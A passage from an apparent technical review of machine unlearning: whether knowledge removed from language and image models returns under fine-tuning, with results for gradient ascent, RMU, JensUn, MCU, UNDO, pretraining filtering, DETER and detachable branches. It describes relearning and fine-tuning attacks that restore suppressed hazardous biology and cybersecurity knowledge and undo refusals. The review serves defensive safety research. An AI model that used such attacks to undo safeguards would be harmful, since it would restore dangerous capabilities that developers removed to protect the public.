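The overlap between facts also matters in theory. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single gradient ascent step of the right size can unlearn an example when the training examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, find that gradient ascent methods often fail when the forget and retain sets are statistically related, even if they are only correlated. The unlearned model can end up further from a retrained model than the original was. Both studies judge unlearning against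 retraining rather than by relearning attacks, but they suggest that the same loss can succeed or fail depending on the data.

### Reading the weights of small networks

In a large model, researchers can only infer whether knowledge has survived unlearning. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that had each learned to recognise several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers could read from the weights which inputs belonged to which clause.

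The researchers removed a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent and task vectors change the trained network, while the third method trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then fine-tuned each network either on the removed clause or only on other clauses. The table covers formulas in which no two clauses share an input.

| Method | Change in the pattern of clause weights | Epochs to recover, trained on the lost clause | Runs with no recovery, trained on other clauses |
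|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 54% |
| Task vectors | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 17% |
| New network | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | 100% |

The change is a cosine distance, so 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one, regardless of the overall size of the weights. Gradient ascent could have shrunk all the weights by the same factor and the change would still be 0, much as lowering $g$ in the made-up model left its facts intact. Whether or not it did, the pattern that identifies the clause was still there.

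Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning on other clauses brings the removed clause back by accident or by reversing the removal. After removal with task vectors, 96% to 100% of the average movement lay along the line between the changed weights and the original ones, compared with 77% to 99% after gradient ascent. With only four to eight weights in each comparison, a random direction would score about 30% to 40%, so accident is unlikely.

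In this experiment, Kodama and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain term, although they chose its settings to protect the other clauses. The new network differed from the others in both its training data and its starting weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights as cleanly as the work on Korean does.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, examined larger language models by mixing their weights before and after unlearning:

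$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

As $t$ rose from 0 to 1, the mixtures behaved like the original model for much of the way, then forgetting increased quickly. They stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word before they lost the knowledge in it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later, which would mean that a removal that stops early is likely to be shallow. But training doesn't follow this straight line, and exact wording may be easier to disrupt than knowledge, so training could produce a different order.

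They used the same technique to compare methods. Earlier research suggests that two models work in similar ways if they can be mixed without a sudden change in performance. On the forget set, gradient ascent mixed smoothly with every other method, although it has no retain term. NPO was the only method that mixed smoothly with a retrained model. The gradient ascent result fits the view that the retain term has little influence on how a model suppresses the forget set. However, the unlearned models all started from the same weights, so they might mix well for that reason alone.

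### Do the weights need to move further?

Small weight changes may not explain why removals are shallow. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues that links resistance to relearning with distance from the original weights, but their own results fit this poorly. In the 3B model, a pruning method moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO did (192 against 1.5), yet more of the forgotten answers came back after pruning. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, and it was −0.10 without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own method.

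They argue that the choice of weights matters more. The gradient for a weight includes the activation that the weight multiplies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the incoming activation and $\delta_i$ measures how the loss responds to the output. If $x_j$ is close to zero for all the fine-tuning text, the weight hardly changes. A removal should therefore survive fine-tuning on ordinary text if it lies in weights that only the forgotten material uses. A score based on this idea had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery, or −0.74 without their own method.

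That score is nearly the same for gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, so much of the correlation probably reflects the difference between pruning and training. Model editing results also suggest that other factors matter, since AlphaEdit's edits lie in little-used directions and still wore away faster than MEMIT's.

Training for longer might also make a removal deeper, depending on the loss. Dolgova and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a model can classify inputs by a shortcut that always works or by a second feature. The second feature gives the right answer on the retain set and the wrong one on the forget set, so a model trained on both sets ignores it. A model retrained on the retain set alone relies on it almost entirely.

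One way to unlearn the forget set is to train on it with random labels. Even with unlimited training, the strength of the shortcut relative to the second feature then approaches

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data. If that share is 1%, the shortcut remains about 50 times as strong, whereas under retraining the ratio falls to zero. Gradient ascent does reach the retrained model's balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining. In this example, more training would fix one method and never fix the other, so the form of the forget term makes a real difference.

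### Is everything added by brief fine-tuning fragile?

Edited facts fade during unrelated fine-tuning, and training on ten examples can undo trained refusal. Both were added to a finished model by a short round of changes, and unlearning may be fragile for the same reason. Deeb and Roger suspected that this was also why their invented birthdays were easier to remove than pretrained facts.

The evidence supports this only as a tendency. The same birthdays came back after RMU, so even knowledge added by fine-tuning can outlast an attempt to remove it. Edits made with MALMEN survived fine-tuning about as well as facts from pretraining did. ROME, MEMIT and UCE change the weights by formula rather than by fine-tuning, yet attacks can still recover much of what they replaced. If fragility has a general cause, that cause must apply to small changes to a trained model however developers make them.

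Whether a suppressed fact returns also depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited selected weights to suppress a secret that a model had memorised. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, wherever the edit was made, but fifty steps on background text without the secret did not. The rapid relearning is weak evidence that the secret had survived, because a model that had never seen it might learn such a short string almost as fast. A fair test of whether edits are fragile in general would add some facts to a model and remove others, with changes of similar size, and then fine-tune it on text unrelated to either.

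### Which techniques do these tests cover?

The direct tests are almost all on unlearning.

| Suspected cause | Direct tests | Indirect evidence from other techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The retain term | Unlearning in language models | ESD has no retain term, but the celebrities it erased returned |
| A forget term that scores only samples | Unlearning in small language models and image classifiers | Refusal training that covered more of the reply fixed one weakness |
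| Starting from existing weights | Unlearning in small language models and two-layer networks | None that separates it from the other causes |
| Fragility of all brief changes | None that compares additions with removals | Edits and refusals can both wear away |

The most useful evidence on refusal comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Llama 2 to refuse partway through a harmful reply. This in effect added half-finished harmful replies to the forget set. The model then seldom continued such replies, but fine-tuning could still undo its refusals. The gap in the forget set had caused the model to continue harmful replies, but its weakness to fine-tuning needs another explanation.

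Model editing is the best place to look for a fault in the objective because MEMIT and UCE calculate the exact minimum of their least-squares sum, which rules out incomplete training as an explanation. The old facts and concepts often survive because the sum covers only chosen inputs to chosen matrices, and the rest of the network can still produce the old output. But this limited coverage comes partly from the choice of which weights to change, and someone could make the same choice with a different loss.

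In image generators, too, one method can give opposite results on different data. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned generators with retrained controls after 50 steps of fine-tuning on 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than its control on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. ESD was particularly resistant in these tests, even though concepts it had erased from Stable Diffusion came back easily in other studies.

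## What makes a removal last?

Removals last longest when developers intervene during pretraining or replace many of the model's weights afterwards. Changing only the loss takes less compute, and two recent unlearning methods that do this resist relearning far better than the standard ones, at least in models of up to nine billion weights. No method stops an attacker with enough data from teaching the model the subject again, so the practical aim is to make relearning take much more time and resources.

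### Better losses for a finished model

JensUn, a forerunner of the JensUn++ method in the Challenger experiment, trains a model to answer "No idea" on the forget set. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, measure the distance from that answer with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the usual cross-entropy:

$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

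Here $P$ is the model's predicted probabilities and $Q$ is the target, which is the refusal in the forget term and the original model's predictions in the retain term.

This choice matters most at the start of training. If the model gives the next word of the refusal a probability of $q$, the total push on its word scores is $2(1-q)$ with cross-entropy and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with the new divergence. For $q = 0.001$, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain term exerts no push at this stage, because the model still matches the original. Cross-entropy therefore makes large changes before the retain term can oppose them, and in a comparison by Singh and colleagues, the quality of the model's answers fell early and never recovered. JensUn makes smaller changes at the start, which allows longer training without this loss of quality.

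Researchers made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn 100 facts about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials. A fact counted as revealed if the model gave it in response to any of 15 rewordings of a question, with or without other questions first. Before unlearning, the model revealed 76% of the facts.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
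|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence, 400 steps | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Doubling the length of unlearning made JensUn's removal much more durable but did not help gradient difference. With gradient difference, the model revealed 53% of the facts after fine-tuning on the retain set at either length. JensUn's main advantage may therefore be that a model can undergo more of it and remain usable.

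When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the forgotten facts about two of the subjects, it revealed 5% of the facts about the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The fine-tuning didn't supply those facts, so at least some of them must still have been in the weights. A refusal that survived the fine-tuning would score as well as deletion on this test. Larger removals were also harder. On a dataset about famous people, increasing the number of people to be forgotten from 10 to 20 with the same settings raised the share of facts revealed from 6.1% to 16.9%.

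In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along each one. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Standard unlearning mostly moved the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Movement along the minor directions was much more likely to last.

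According to their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 99% of the change, a direction with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 4.5%.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that moving along those directions no longer lowers the loss. They also combined MCU with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient at each training step. Their base method, MLP Breaking, turns the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions. They attacked the model with Deeb and Roger's split-facts test, fine-tuning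 it on 80% of the WMDP questions and testing it on the rest.

| Method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity. With both techniques, biology accuracy after the attack was close to chance, while the general exam score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. CIR accounted for most of the effect. MCU alone barely helped, which fits poorly with the theory. One reason may be that MCU restricts the loss but not the resulting weight change, which can still move the activations in dominant directions.

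The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random or middle-ranked directions instead, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. They focused on relearning, so it is less clear how the method would fare against jailbreaks or weight rounding.

AlphaEdit also confines its changes to little-used directions, yet its edits wear away quickly. It avoids directions that are common in the retained inputs, whereas MCU avoids those that are common in the forget set, which are the ones an attacker's data will affect most.

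A carefully controlled loss doesn't guarantee durability. *BLADE* uses a forget term that switches off for each word once the model is uncertain enough about it:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p)\right)\right]$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when every word is equally likely. $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is 0.7, so the model has to reach 70% of the maximum entropy. Before each forgetting step, three steps of ordinary training repair the retained knowledge. If the retain loss exceeds a limit, its weight in the objective rises, and it later falls ten times more slowly.

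This method kept the model stable through four consecutive rounds of unlearning and made it resistant to reworded questions and jailbreaks. It took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as most rival methods but needed much less memory. Fine-tuning on the forget set still weakened the unlearning. *BLADE* attributes this to stopping training as soon as the traces of the forgotten text are gone from the model's predictions, which leaves no safety margin. The method also freezes the original weights and trains small adapters alongside them, so a developer can easily reverse a mistake, but anyone who receives the adapters as separate files can also switch them off.

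This attack supplied the forgotten text itself, whereas JensUn faced related facts, so the results don't show which method is more durable.

### Protecting refusals, edits and erased concepts

Many protective methods for refusal and image erasure, such as TAR, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, simulate an attack during training. These three resisted some attacks better than ordinary methods did, but TAR and STEREO badly damaged the models' other abilities.

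In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version of the idea. They used circuit breakers to suppress hazardous biology in a language model with 6.9 billion weights. In a second version they added latent adversarial training, in which they disturbed the model's activations at six layers to bring the unwanted behaviour back and trained the model to resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid both versions, so training against attacks on the activations gave little protection against changes to the weights. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, however, Wikipedia text restored nothing.

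Other protections restrict the later fine-tuning instead of changing the model in advance. Examples include limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first words of Llama 2's replies and freezing early layers to preserve ROME's edits. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose such limits because it runs the training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without them.

### Replacing the weights

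Unlearned models relearned the material quickly even when their outputs matched those of a model that had never seen it, so Lee and colleagues focused on the weights. Their simplest remedy is to make a model unlearn something by a standard method, then distill it by training a new model from random weights to imitate it on ordinary pretraining text. The new model learns the unlearned model's behavior but doesn't inherit any abilities hidden in the old weights.

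In the experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the copies relearned what had been removed much more slowly than the models they were copied from, and some were nearly as slow as a control trained on filtered data. The benefit depends on how well the original unlearning worked. Copying an arithmetic model that RMU had left with 62% accuracy on problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should not helped less than copying one that scored 80% and 1.3%.

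Training a fresh copy costs a great deal of computation. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces the cost by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ controls the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and when both are 1 the model is fully reinitialized. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it regains about 95% of its performance on the retained task.

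More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 gave a noticeable benefit, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Shrinking the old weights mattered more than the amount of noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

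The results were less impressive on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to WMDP knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, shrinking every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. This made the unlearning more resistant to relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The evidence that UNDO can match retraining therefore comes from small models.

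The idea may still appeal to developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because unlearning the material first would add little to the cost. Refusal tuning alone would be a poor substitute for unlearning, because a chatbot that refuses to explain something but still picks the right answer from a list could pass the knowledge on to the smaller model.

### Keeping the material out of pretraining

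O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text about hazardous biology and some with it filtered out, to test how well filtering withstands fine-tuning.

Their filter works in two stages. It first checks each document against a list of key terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which determines whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so this stage used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

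The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining, and their knowledge of other subjects showed no decline. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve their hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, well above random guessing. An attack could therefore raise a model's score by teaching it to pick the longest answer, without restoring its knowledge. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Disturbing the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their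 scores on the added test, so the models had probably learned a better way of guessing.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the researchers put a passage with the answer in the prompt. Models with circuit breakers failed such questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Using both defences together protected against more attacks than either did alone, but fine-tuning a model and then putting the passage in its prompt defeated every combination.

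Teaching the model falsehoods did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of pretraining. Fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounds like biology helps a model guess.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that expert virology requires precise facts from a few documents, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request does not. If so, filtering can support refusal by reducing the harmful knowledge a model could output, but it can't make the refusal itself last.

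The protection that 10,000 steps provides depends on the attacker. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous collection might be even harder to put together.

By 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

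### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active forgetting to filtering. They ranked the documents in a large educational web collection by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. They then pretrained language models on the rest, taking one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. This is in effect gradient difference, with retain and forget steps alternating throughout pretraining.

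To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. They compared DETER with filtering alone, with a finer filter that hides individual medical words, and with RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text this fine-tuning took for each model.

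| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Word-level filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering and nearly 14 times as much as undoing RMU. DETER also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject it was supposed to keep, less than RMU did.

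RMU and DETER used the same amount of medical text, and both combine a forget term with a retain term. RMU was easy to undo and DETER much harder, so the two-term objective can't by itself explain quick relearning. When the removal happens seems to matter a great deal. But the methods also differ in their loss, since RMU scrambles activations while DETER lowers the probability of words, and DETER's retain term had all of pretraining to repair any damage. A cleaner test would apply DETER's alternating steps to a finished model, with the same number of ordinary steps between them.

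Suppression doesn't have to begin at the start of pretraining, when the weights are random. When Glarou and Jaggi began it 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps, the 521-million-weight model became slightly harder to attack (16 times as hard as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times), although it lost more biology knowledge. However, filtering had already removed most medical text from its training data. In the smallest model, suppression without filtering also slowed the attack but did more general damage for the same protection.

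One of their checks shows that a test run before the attack can be very misleading. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients to guide the next step. In the main experiments, ordinary training and suppression had separate records. When they shared one, the smallest model's loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which made it look as if far more medical knowledge had been removed. Nearly all of this extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the attack needed about as much text as it did with separate records. Sharing the record also did enormous damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

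These attacks needed far fewer tokens than the 300 million that filtering withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers measure success differently. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful when the model predicts medical papers well enough, while *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts. The 0.10 million tokens that undid filtering are about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine but may be enough to teach it the style of medical papers. Part of DETER's advantage might therefore be resistance to learning that style. On medical exam questions, the two largest DETER models did score below the filtered ones throughout a longer attack, but by the end they were level with the models that had word-level filtering.

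The DETER result is also small-scale, and it uses medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The largest model has about a billion weights, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Every protected model eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss. The largest needed 2.09 million tokens to do so, only 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

### A detachable part for image generators

Filtering has a particular drawback for images, because discarding a picture of a rifle on a beach also discards what a model could learn from it about sand, light and shadow. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep such pictures but try to confine the forbidden concept to a part of the network that they can remove.

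The method splits the attention layers into branches with separate weights, and another AI model divides each caption between them. For an image of a rifle on sand, the restricted branch receives "an assault rifle" and the shared branch receives "a dark object resting on sand". After pretraining, the developers delete the restricted branch. In a small demonstration, the researchers treated the digits 5 to 9 as forbidden and showed the model thick strokes only on those digits. Without the restricted branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, but could not draw the forbidden digits.

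They then trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures, and restricted 11 categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. These categories appeared in about 38% of the pictures.

| Training | Restricted concept drawn when requested | Score for following other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 56.42% | 84.21 |
| Unrestricted pictures only | 5.87% | 79.30 |
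| All pictures, restricted branch removed | 13.29% | 82.31 |

The detachable branch recovered more than half of the quality lost to filtering, but the model drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered model did. Some knowledge of those concepts had probably leaked into the shared weights. These tests all use prompts, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would bring the concepts back.

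Sundara Rajan and colleagues also compared their approach with erasure after training. They kept 131 kinds of dog and related animals from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and restricted the other 869 categories. After UCE erased those categories, a classifier still recognised them in 7% of the pictures requested, and the model scored only 0.31 for following permitted prompts (higher is better). With the detachable branch, the figures were 0% and 0.63.

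The approach works only for concepts that developers know they want to restrict before pretraining. To test whether it could also help later, Sundara Rajan and colleagues added the branches to a finished model and retrained it on all the original data. After they removed the restricted branch, the classifier recognised none of the forbidden categories, as in the model built with branches from the start. But the retrained model's pictures still covered much more of the variety found in real pictures of those categories, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.22 for the model built with branches. The researchers suspect that the new layers adapted to the old network around them and relearned some of its knowledge.
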